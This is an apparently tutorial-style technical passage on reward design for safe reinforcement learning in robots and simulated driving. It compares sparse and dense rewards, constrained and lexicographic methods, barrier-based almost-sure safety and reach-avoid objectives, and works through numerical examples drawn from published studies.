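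The copy is valid evidence because the goal doesn't change how the floor and wheels work. The policy takes the goal as an input, so practice reaching (2, 1) also helps it reach nearby places and eventually (4, 0). A robot that almost never reaches its assigned goal still gets examples of success from nearly every episode.

This method can make risky routes look safer than they are. Suppose a robot drives through a narrow gap 100 times and crashes 20 times. Only the 80 successful runs can supply extra copies in which the goal lies beyond the gap, because the robot never got that far in the others. Crashes are therefore underrepresented in the data about goals on the far side. The bias disappears if the same action in the same state always has the same result.

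In *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework*, Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues (2025) used hindsight relabelling for a simulated 100-kilogram rover that steers with both its front and rear wheels. The rover can't turn on the spot, so it sometimes has to drive away from the goal to line itself up. A reward for getting closer would penalise that manoeuvre, so they chose a sparse reward.

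Their full reward is not very sparse, however:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| More than 15 cm from the goal | −1 |
| Within 15 cm of the goal | 1 |
| Less than 5 cm from the obstacle | −10 |
| Outside the 8-metre square | −100 |

Relabelling the goal removed the need for a progress term, but it couldn't determine how strongly the rover should avoid the obstacle, so the designers added penalties by hand. The rover acts 40 times a second, and one step spent almost touching the obstacle incurs the same penalty as ten steps, or a quarter of a second, of ordinary driving.

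The penalty for leaving the square has an odd relationship with the discount factor. At 0.99, a reward of −1 at every step forever adds up to −100. A rover that drives for $n$ steps and then leaves gets

$$-\frac{1-0.99^n}{1-0.99} - 100\cdot 0.99^n = -100$$

whatever $n$ is. If the learner treats leaving as the end of the task, the reward gives it no reason to prefer staying inside and never reaching the goal. This does little harm to a rover that usually succeeds, but a slightly smaller penalty would have favoured driving out.

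The trained rover reached 97% of its targets, and 95% of a newly drawn set. A method from an earlier paper reached 29% and 24%. The two methods differed in more than relabelling, and the researchers didn't test their own without relabelling. The rover trained with one obstacle that was always in the same place, and the researchers didn't report collisions separately. Still, the rover learned difficult manoeuvres without a progress reward.

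### Easier starts and borrowed controllers

A *curriculum* starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder as the agent improves. In the corridor, a robot that starts 10 steps from the goal succeeds in about a third of its first episodes. Once it succeeds reliably, the designer moves the start back to 20 steps, and the robot only has to get to positions from which it can already reach the goal. Vasan and colleagues instead started with a loose definition of reaching the target and gradually tightened it, and demonstrated this on two robot arms. Neither curriculum changes the final reward, but the designer has to know which versions of the task are easy.

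Another option is to let an existing controller find the goal. In *Handling sparse rewards in reinforcement learning using model predictive control*, Dawood, Dengler and colleagues (2023) trained a wheeled robot on experience from a *model predictive controller*, which repeatedly simulates a short way ahead and picks the best plan. The learner sees successful runs from the start, so it doesn't need a progress reward. They report more successes and fewer collisions and timeouts than with reinforcement learning alone, both in simulation and on a real robot.

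The controller doesn't have to be good at avoiding obstacles. Gassert and Althoff's training failed until they added a controller that drove straight at the goal and got stuck whenever the obstacle was in the way. At each step, the system executed either the controller's action or the learner's, and in one version it chose the action with the higher estimated value. The learner then succeeded with the sparse reward, though the combined system still used the controller for over 90% of steps. In the example they show, the learner took over mainly behind the obstacle, where the controller got stuck.

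In a second version, the learner decided when to take control. With a sparse reward, it always let the controller act and never found a way around the obstacle. Gassert and Althoff fixed this with a small penalty for proposing actions that differed from the controller's, which added another coefficient to choose.

A planner can also supply the reward. Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, scatter points across the free space, connect neighbouring points with collision-free paths and calculate the shortest route from each point to the goal. The robot receives a fixed reward each time it gets closer to the goal along this network than it has been before. Unlike straight-line distance, this measure accounts for walls. Luo and Cai found that it improved learning in cluttered spaces, but the full reward again combines a goal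 bonus, a progress reward and a collision penalty. Because the progress reward is the same however much closer the robot gets, the robot can collect more by making many small improvements than a few large ones. Luo and Cai limit this by making the goal bonus much larger.

### One reward for driving

The strongest evidence for simpler rewards comes from simulated driving. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the usual mixture of terms with a single payment for completing the route. The reward at each step is

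$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward when the car commits a lesser fault, such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts a final penalty $T$ of 1.

This reward is simple but dense, since it gives the car points for nearly every metre of progress. Like a sparse reward, it limits how much the car can collect. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car gains nothing by repeating part of it. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with an older reward, from a system called Roach, that gives the car points at every step for matching a desired speed, position and direction. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward for speed. Some cars learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

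The researchers trained both with the same standard algorithm, PPO, and varied the *mini-batch*, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm uses for each update. Large mini-batches make it practical to run many simulators at once. The table gives the average driving score and its standard deviation over five training runs. The score combines route completion with deductions for infractions.

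| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the usual mini-batch, the simpler reward performed worse, as earlier researchers had found. With a larger mini-batch, the Roach agents got stuck standing still on many routes because this earned good position and direction rewards. The two rewards gave similar scores at their best, so the simple reward helped mainly by allowing training to be scaled up. CaRL scored 64 after training for 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384. Roach scored 22 with its original settings and hit other vehicles about seven times as often, but it trained on only a thirtieth as much experience. A hand-written planner scored highest, at 73, although it had extra information about upcoming hazards.

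CaRL has no large explicit penalty for collisions, but a crash ends the episode. Ignoring discounting and lesser faults, the car then loses the points for the rest of the route plus a penalty $T$ of 1. The total loss is 81 points if it has completed 20% of the route but only 6 if it has completed 95%, so the same collision is penalised much less near the destination. A car that drives halfway and crashes still earns 49 points, while one that stays parked earns none. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that, early in training, the car wouldn't be punished for starting to drive.

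CaRL needed a different reward in another simulator, nuPlan, where episodes always last 15 seconds, even if the car has already completed its route. After completing the route, the car could get no more reward, so it had no incentive to avoid a crash. The modified reward added a bonus for each moment the car survived. With this change, CaRL outscored the other purely learned planners tested.

### Opponents that improve

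In *self-play*, an agent trains among copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum for driving, because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), simulated drivers trained this way covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost less than $8,000.

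The trained policy beat the best previous systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In simulated traffic it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. On one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another simulated vehicle drove into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision.

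Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use a weighted sum as their reward, though they call it minimalistic. Its terms cover reaching goals, colliding, staying centred and aligned in the lane, running red lights and stop signs, and accelerating too sharply. Instead of tuning the weights, they gave each simulated driver its own random weights and fed these to the policy as inputs. A single policy therefore learned driving styles ranging from cautious to aggressive.

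This helps when weights only work in one environment, because someone can change them later without retraining. But someone still has to choose the weights before the car drives, as Jaeger and colleagues point out. They also suggest that learning so many driving styles may require more experience. They report a similar nuPlan score, 93.1 against 93.8, from one billion steps instead of one trillion, although their simulator was slower, so they used about the same total computing power.

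*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used a similar approach with different software and several changes to the training, aiming for eventual use in the city of Tartu. Its policies did not drive as well, which shows how much can depend on the details, but the random weights did produce the intended variety of behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) raises a separate concern that cars trained only among copies of themselves may behave in ways that people can't predict or coordinate with.

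Drone racing comes closer to a truly sparse reward. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones to win races against each other and compared them with drones trained alone to make progress along a racing line. The drones trained to race each other learned to fly close to their physical limits, overtake and block. They outperformed those trained alone in simulation and in real flight, especially on courses with obstacles, and their skills transferred more reliably from simulation to real drones.

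The comparison changes both the reward and the presence of opponents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. A reward for winning also determines how heavily a crash is penalized relative to losing. If losing and crashing both earn nothing, a drone that is about to lose has no incentive to avoid a risky overtaking move, so this reward suits racing better than delivery.

### A comparison where only the reward changes

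*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) separates the effect of the reward more clearly. Bates and colleagues trained agents to protect simulated computer networks from an attacker, with 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. To compare the agents fairly, they counted how many machines the attacker controlled at each step, whatever reward the agent had been trained on.

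| Training reward | Simple networks of 2 to 50 machines | Office network of 13 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 when the network is secure | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| 1 when it is secure, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| −1 for each machine under attack control | 6.29 | not tested |
| Dense reward with several hand-set penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In the simple networks, the worst outcome was losing every machine. In the office network, it was damage to the main server, and the network counted as "secure" only if the attacker also stayed in its least important part.

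The two reward functions that gave a positive reward for a secure network did best in both simulators, although their advantage was small in the office network. The one that only penalised the worst outcome did worst. Bates and colleagues explain that as an agent trained this way improves, it fails less often and so has less to learn from. They advise against sparse rewards based only on failure.

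Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier driving reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. Under this reward, a car that never moves gets the best possible score if other traffic reacts to it. The system still learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because the simulator replayed recorded traffic, which would run into a stationary car. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by using sparse collision labels only to learn which actions are admissible and by handling the goal separately.

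In the office network, agents rewarded for a secure network had a good average result, but they let the attacker damage the main server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for agents given the dense reward. Their worst 5% of test results were also worse, with 3.11 compromised machines against 2.02. However, they were much better at stopping the attacker from gaining high-level access elsewhere. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the server matters compared with everything else, and setting a collision penalty requires the same kind of judgement.

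Exploration was unusually easy in this study because every episode began with a secure or nearly secure network, so the agents started at or near the goal and had to stay there. Bates and colleagues say this is partly why sparse rewards worked, and they don't claim that the result holds in other safety-critical fields. A robot that has to cross a room, by contrast, starts away from its goal and has to reach it before earning a sparse reward.

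### Frequent success and missing subgoals

The successful systems all gave the learner useful feedback early. CaRL rewards the first metre of driving, the security agents begin at their goal, and Vasan and colleagues chose time limits that let random movements hit the target. Most also trained in simulators that needed little compute, so they could collect far more experience than a real robot could. In self-play and racing, the opponents kept the task hard as the agents improved.

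Sparse training is much less likely to work when the agent has to complete an unrewarded step first. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, studied a grid world in which four agents must all reach an exit. Coloured laser beams stand in their way, and an agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass. Agents receive a reward of 1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit, and touching a beam of another colour gives −1 and ends the episode. Getting past a beam earns no reward, even though no agent can finish without doing so.

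Five learning algorithms failed to solve this task, including two designed to discover useful subgoals. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that those two can only recognise a subgoal if it leads to some reward. In a smaller version with two beams, the researchers added a reward for the first time each agent crossed a beam, using potential-based shaping so that the best policy stayed the same. The agents then learned much faster. When the reward came one to four steps after the crossing, longer delays led to worse policies, even though the agents received just as many rewards.

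They also showed that more frequent rewards don't necessarily make a task easier. They removed up to four unrewarded moves from a small maze in which 3 of the 101 possible moves led to the goal. This raised the share of rewarded moves from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%, but random exploration reached the exit less often because some useful routes were gone. A robot that must open a door before it can cross a room may get no help from a reward at the far wall, but a small reward at the door could be enough to get it started.

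## Can constraints or strict priorities replace weights?

Both sparse and dense rewards need a number for how bad a collision is compared with not reaching the goal. Instead, a designer can set a limit on collisions and train the agent to perform as well as it can within that limit. The designer can also rank safety above reaching the goal, so that the agent considers the goal only when choosing between actions that are about equally safe. Both approaches still require a number, but it can be a risk of collision, which people can understand and debate without knowing the rest of the reward.

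### A limit instead of a weight

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps a cost separate from the reward. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, $J_C$ is then the probability that an episode ends in a collision, and a limit of 0.03 allows three collisions per hundred episodes on average.

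The usual way to train such an agent is to combine reward and cost in a *Lagrangian*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

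The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the agent collides more often than the limit allows and falls otherwise. At any moment the agent is maximising an ordinary weighted-sum reward with $\lambda$ as the collision penalty, but the designer no longer sets that penalty by hand.

In room A from the earlier example, the shortcut earns 8.5 before any collision penalty and has a 5% collision risk, while the detour earns 6.8 and has a 2% risk. Suppose the designer allows a 3% risk, the multiplier starts at 50, the step size is 1,000, and the agent finds the best route before each update.

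| Multiplier | Shortcut | Detour | Best route | Collision risk | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 5.8 | shortcut | 5% | +20 |
| 70 | 5.0 | 5.4 | detour | 2% | −10 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 5.6 | detour | 2% | −10 |

The multiplier is now back at 50, and the cycle repeats. Over the cycle, the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time, so its risk averages 3%, but none of the individual policies has a 3% risk. If training stops when the multiplier is 50, the designer gets a robot that always takes the shortcut and crashes in 5% of runs. Smaller steps would reduce the swings in the multiplier, but the best route would still change each time the multiplier crossed 57.

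In room B, the multiplier rises to about 160 under the same limit, and the agent switches between the detour and waiting. The detour has a 10% risk there, so the agent can take it in only three runs out of ten. The algorithm has found a different penalty for each room, which a designer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

But a penalty works better than a limit for a designer who wants the robot to take the detour in both rooms. Any penalty between 57 and 160 produces this behavior. If a risk limit applies to each room separately, the robot always takes the detour only when the limit is exactly 2% in room A and 10% in room B, so no single limit works for both. A designer who accepts a 10% risk in room B but refuses 5% in room A is weighing risk against delay, and a penalty expresses that preference better. If the designer won't accept more than 3% in any room, they should want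 the robot to wait in room B most of the time.

If the robot trains in both rooms at once, the rooms are equally common and the limit is 6% on average, one multiplier applies to both and the robot takes the detour in both. Its crash risk is 2% in room A and 10% in room B, so it meets the limit only because room A brings the average down. The limit also doesn't control the risk in rooms where the robot didn't train. If it learns the detour in room A and then takes it in room B, it crashes in 10% of runs, whatever the limit was during training.

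### Several requirements at once

Limits are more attractive when a task has several requirements, because each one multiplies the number of possible weight combinations. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied such a task in a video-game arena. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven values for the weight on each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for three million steps with every combination.

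| Requirements | Combinations tried | Met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two successful combinations of weights were 0.1 for the marker with 2 for the lava, and 0.25 for the marker with 1 for the lava. Looking at the marker hardly interfered with reaching the goal, but the lava was often in the way, so its weight was much harder to set.

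Other weights might still satisfy all three requirements, since the grid was coarse. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search could help. But an engineer who had trained 343 agents without getting a usable one would have good reason to try another approach.

Roy and colleagues replaced the weights with limits on how often each behaviour occurs. Each cost is 1 at a step where the agent shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour. This makes limits easier to choose than for arbitrary costs. In one earlier study, researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find out what range of costs was realistic.

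A share of time is a poor measure of collisions, though. A limit of 1% allows five steps in collision in a 500-step episode, which could be one scrape lasting five steps or five separate crashes. A designer would do better to limit the share of episodes that contain a collision.

The constrained agents solved the task and kept within the limit when given one requirement at a time, but when given five at once, they met all five and failed to reach the goal. They had settled on a trivial behaviour that satisfied the constraints, and almost any change to it would have broken one of them. Freezing therefore recurred even without a large penalty.

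Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes, which ruled out policies that stayed safe by doing nothing. This worked better when the multiplier for the success constraint also increased the weight on the ordinary dense reward, which guided the agent toward the goal. The final agents met all the requirements and succeeded at the task. The method also worked with four behavioural requirements in a much larger world with buildings, mountains and tunnels, where training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80%.

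A different problem arises if no policy can satisfy the limit, because the cost then stays above it and the multiplier keeps rising. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under a ban on touching the ground, then switching to a requirement it could meet. The multiplier had grown so large that training became unstable and performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1 prevented the collapse.

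Roy and colleagues also had to choose how often to update the multipliers. When they updated them very frequently using a large sample of older experience, the multipliers overshot, because much of that experience came from policies the agent no longer followed. Waiting for enough fresh experience slowed training. The designer therefore still has to tune how the multipliers are updated, even though the weights are no longer set by hand.

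Safety researchers had already been using constraints for some time. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that records safety costs separately from rewards. Roy and colleagues cite it as one of several papers that found Lagrangian methods could produce good policies within the limits by the end of training. This finding doesn't establish how often the agent breaks the limits during training.

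### Safety first, then the goal

*Lexicographic* reinforcement learning puts the objectives in strict order of priority. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a separate action-value function for each objective. With safety first and the goal second, the agent keeps the actions

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \Big\{a : Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a') - \tau\Big\}$$

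and picks the one with the highest $Q_{\text{goal}}(s,a)$. Yu and colleagues' method is also a priority rule, with admissibility first and the goal second.

The *slack* $\tau$ is how much safety the agent may give up to reach the goal. Some slack is necessary because learned values are never exact. Two equally safe actions might have estimated collision risks of 2.01% and 2.02%, and with no slack the agent would always take the first and ignore the goal.

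Suppose the safety value is minus the collision risk and the robot chooses its whole route at the start. In room A, waiting has no risk, so the robot waits if the slack is below 2 percentage points, takes the detour if it is at least 2 but less than 5, and takes the shortcut if it is 5 or more. In room B, the robot takes the detour only if the slack is at least 10 points but less than 20. No single slack produces the detour in both rooms, so a strict priority, like a risk limit, would need a separate setting for each room.

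Slack has an advantage over a fixed limit when the designer doesn't know how safe the robot can be. Suppose people sometimes walk into a stationary robot, so that even waiting carries a 4% risk and every route is riskier. A 3% limit is impossible to meet, so its multiplier grows without bound. A slack of 2 percentage points is measured from the safest available choice, so it allows any route with a risk of up to 6%.

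Slack is harder to interpret when the agent makes a new choice at every step, because it can use the slack each time. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once learning has converged, the total loss in the first objective is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, a slack of 0.1 percentage points per step can add up to 10 points. To guarantee a loss of at most 2 points, the designer would have to set the slack at 0.02 points per step, and a neural network may not estimate risks that precisely.

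Skalse and colleagues also prove that their value-based algorithms converge to a policy with exactly the right priorities. The proof requires that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the slack is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. This presumably means the smallest non-zero difference, since otherwise there could be no ties and the second objective would never matter. The designer generally can't know that difference in advance. They call the condition quite strong, and they don't guarantee safety during learning.

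A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. These algorithms optimise safety first, then goal-reaching more slowly, using Lagrange multipliers to keep safety from getting worse. Each update adds the objectives together with coefficients that change during training, so even a strict priority can become a weighted sum inside the algorithm, with weights the designer doesn't see.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods of this kind as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and point out that some fail to reach the goal state. Skalse and colleagues' proof partly addresses this criticism, but its conditions rarely hold for a robot that uses a neural network.

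### Reusing what the agent knows about safety

Comparing every action is easy when there are four of them and impossible when the action is a continuous speed and steering angle. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for continuous actions. For two objectives, it uses the combined value

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a) = \ln c(s,a) + Q_{\text{goal}}(s,a)$$

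where $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the action is within a slack $\varepsilon$ of the safest one and 0 otherwise. Since $\ln 1 = 0$ and $\ln 0 = -\infty$, a permitted action keeps its goal value and a forbidden one can never win, however much it would help with the goal.

This looks like a weighted sum, but the safety term is either zero or minus infinity. The infinite penalty lets the method enforce strict priority, which Skalse and Abate showed ordinary rewards can't express. The designer couldn't have written this penalty into the reward beforehand, because which actions receive it depends on the safety values the agent has learned.

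The agent first learns the safety objective alone, then learns to reach the goal using only the permitted actions. In the first stage, Rietz and colleagues use the entropy bonus described earlier to find as many actions as possible that are nearly as safe as the safest one. If the agent knew only one safe way past an obstacle, it would have no alternatives to choose from when learning to reach the goal.

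The safety values also have to account for the goal. A fast approach to a wall can get a safe rating if the values are calculated as if the robot will brake at the next step. But when the goal helps choose the next action, the robot may keep going. Rietz and colleagues call this kind of mistake an illusion of control. They avoid it by estimating safety values for the combined policy the robot actually follows.

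Keeping the objectives separate lets the agent reuse what it has learned. A designer who moves the goal can combine the existing safety function with a goal function from another task, at first without further training. The result respects the priorities from the start but may serve the goal poorly until the agent adapts, which it can do using stored data. Rietz and colleagues demonstrated learning, reuse and adaptation on simulated robots. The designer still has to decide how much safety is worth giving up and set $\varepsilon$ accordingly.

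### When an average isn't enough

A limit on expected damage still lets the damage vary widely between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that can go left, which earns 1 and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If the expected damage may be at most 5 units, the best policy that doesn't depend on past steps goes left with probability 5/6. The agent then does no damage in 17% of episodes, more than 5 units in 33% and more than 10 in 13%. An agent that counts its damage can go left five times and then go right, which earns the same average reward and never does more than 5 units of damage.

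Averages over time can also hide a dangerous moment. Suppose the safety cost should be at most 0.5 at every step, but it is 0.9 at one step and 0.1 at the next. The average is 0.5, so a limit on the total is met. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) add up only the excesses, so low costs at other steps can't cancel them, and the total violation here is 0.4.

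Their algorithm finds the admissible actions by working backwards from the unsafe states, much like the procedure for computing the viability kernel. The agent doesn't know the dangers at first and treats everything as safe until experience shows otherwise, so some violations are unavoidable. Over a long run, the total number of violations grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps therefore produces about ten times as many violations, and the average per step keeps falling.

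### A yes-or-no test for safety

If the agent must never collide, the safety part of the problem needs no averages at all. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, use a damage signal $D_t$ that is 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise, and require it to stay at 0 with probability 1, or *almost surely*. They add $\log(1-D_t)$ to the reward, which is zero for a harmless step and minus infinity for a harmful one. The value of an action under policy $\pi$ then splits into two parts, an idea that also appears in the earlier *Assured RL* (2020):

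$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{total}}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}_{\text{reward}}(s,a) + B^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The *barrier* $B^\pi$ is 0 if the policy will never cause damage after that action and minus infinity if there is any chance that it will. The best achievable barrier satisfies

$$B^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1-D_{t+1}) + \max_{a'} B^*(s_{t+1},a')\Big]$$

It is 0 exactly when the action is admissible. This equation doesn't include the reward, so an agent can learn the barrier before it has a goal and keep it when the goal changes.

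At first the barrier is 0 everywhere, so every action counts as admissible. After each crash, the agent rules out the action that caused it in that state. Once it has ruled out every action in a state, it also rules out the actions that lead there. This is the same elimination that finds the viability kernel, but the agent does it from experience, without needing a model of the dynamics.

Detecting a danger is easier than measuring it. To estimate an average return, the agent needs many samples of each action, but one crash proves that an action isn't certain to be safe. Castellano and colleagues show that an agent that can sample any state and action at will finds all the unsafe pairs after an expected number of samples of at most

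$$(L+1)\,\frac{N}{\rho}\,\log(N+1)$$

Here $N$ is the number of state-action pairs, $L$ is the longest delay before damage can show up, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. With 1,000 pairs, a delay of 10 steps and a smallest probability of 10%, the bound is about 760,000 samples. The paper describes this bound as loose, but it is finite. The expected number of unsafe actions the agent tries while learning is also finite.

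The method was tested on a simulated robot in a five-metre square with an obstacle in the middle. Positions, headings and actions were rounded to a grid, and the robot learned the barrier over two million episodes. It then learned to reach a goal in one corner using only actions it estimated to be safe. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary agent succeeded in only 49, whether trained for 20,000 or 50,000 episodes.

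This shows that learning the goal is easier with a barrier already in place, and a designer could reuse the barrier for many goals in the same room. It doesn't show that learning a barrier takes less experience overall, because the ordinary agent didn't get the two million extra episodes. The robot also kept further from the obstacle than the ordinary agent. One likely reason is that a crash from one point in a grid cell rules out the action for the whole cell, which is about 24 centimetres wide.

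A yes-or-no test treats a tiny risk the same as a certain crash. In the three rooms, every route carries some risk, so the barrier would reject both the shortcut and the detour, and the agent could only wait. Rare dangers also take a long time to find. If an action causes damage once in 10,000 tries, the agent needs 10,000 tries on average to discover this, and it treats the action as safe until then.

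Castellano and colleagues relax the rule by giving the agent a *budget*, the number of units of damage it may suffer in one episode. The agent adds the remaining budget to its state, and an action is allowed only if the budget covers the worst that could follow. If a corridor has two places where the robot might scrape the wall, it needs a budget of 2 to enter, however unlikely the scrapes are. A budget suits a robot that can survive a few scrapes. It can't limit the risk of a serious crash to 2%, because a budget of 0 forbids the crash and a budget of 1 allows it in every episode.

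### Changing a reward as little as possible

A designer who already knows which actions to forbid may prefer to keep the existing learning algorithm and change only its reward. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, ask for the smallest change that works. "Admissible" here means that an action is on a list the designer supplies, whether or not it keeps a collision avoidable. If $\bar R$ is the original reward and $\hat R$ the new one, the problem is

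$$\min_{\hat R}\ \max_{\pi}\ \|\bar R - \hat R\|_2 - w\,\rho(\pi,\bar R)$$

where $\pi$ can be any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under the new reward, and all such policies must use only admissible actions in the states they visit. The first term is the size of the change, $\rho$ is the policy's score under the original reward, and $w$ is a weight for trading one off against the other. Requiring every near-optimal policy to behave well makes sense because a learning algorithm may not find the very best one.

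Suppose a robot keeps facing the same choice between three manoeuvres, only one of which is allowed, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The allowed manoeuvre must then earn at least 0.5 more reward than either of the others.

| Manoeuvre | Original reward | Lower the others | Raise the allowed one | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner (forbidden) | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Squeeze through a gap (forbidden) | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
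| Go round (allowed) | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Size of the change | | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The solution that changes the rewards least lowers the rewards for forbidden actions to a common level and raises the reward for the allowed action just above it. Banihashem and colleagues give a formula for this whenever actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately.

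A moving robot doesn't meet that condition, and the general problem is much harder. The number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the smallest change to the reward might favour any of them. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating this change is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The result covers approximations off by a factor of almost the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For 10,000 pairs, that square root is 100.

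They therefore solve an easier problem, in which they pick one admissible policy and change the reward to favour it. A search improves the choice of policy step by step. The resulting reward still keeps every near-optimal policy away from forbidden actions, but the change may be larger than necessary.

This hardness result matters most when changing the reward is expensive, for example when the designer is paying people to behave differently. A robot's designer can usually change its reward for nothing. They could subtract a very large amount for every forbidden action, and if an admissible policy exists, all near-optimal policies would avoid those actions. Listing the forbidden actions is harder, because an action such as speeding up can be safe 3 metres from a wall but cause a collision at 2.5 metres.

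## Can one objective say "reach the goal and never collide on the way"?

In a *reach-avoid problem*, the robot has to reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way, and one collision makes the run a failure whatever happens afterwards. An objective can express this if it takes minimums and maximums over time instead of a sum. Collision penalties and limits on expected collisions both use sums over an episode, where a gain at one moment can offset a loss at another, so a robot that hits something early can make up for it by reaching the goal.

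Control engineers have long solved such problems with *Hamilton–Jacobi analysis*, which uses the equations of motion to compute the states from which success is possible. The method usually needs a grid over all the states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so in practice it handles only about five variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method so that an agent can learn these states by trial and error.

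### Scoring a run by its worst moment

The designer writes two functions of the state. The *target margin* $\ell(s)$ is zero or less inside the target and positive outside it. The *failure margin* $h(s)$ is positive inside the failure set and zero or less elsewhere. Distances work well for both. For example, $\ell$ can be the distance to the edge of the target, and $h$ can be the negative of the clearance to the nearest obstacle.

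The reach-avoid value of a run is

$$V = \min_{\tau}\ \max\Big\{\ell(s_\tau),\ \max_{\kappa\le\tau} h(s_\kappa)\Big\}$$

For each step $\tau$, the formula takes the larger of the target margin at that step and the worst failure margin up to then. Its value is the smallest of these numbers. Lower is better, and the value is zero or less exactly when the robot reaches the target without entering the failure set first.

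The table shows scores for three short runs, with margins in metres at steps 0 to 3. For comparison, the last column gives an undiscounted weighted sum with a goal bonus of 10 and a collision penalty of 4, assuming the episode continues after a collision.

| Run | Target margin | Failure margin | Reach-avoid value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | −1, −0.3, −0.6, −1 | −0.3 | 10 |
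| Arrival after a collision | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0.2, −0.6, −1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Stops short of the target | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −0.3, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

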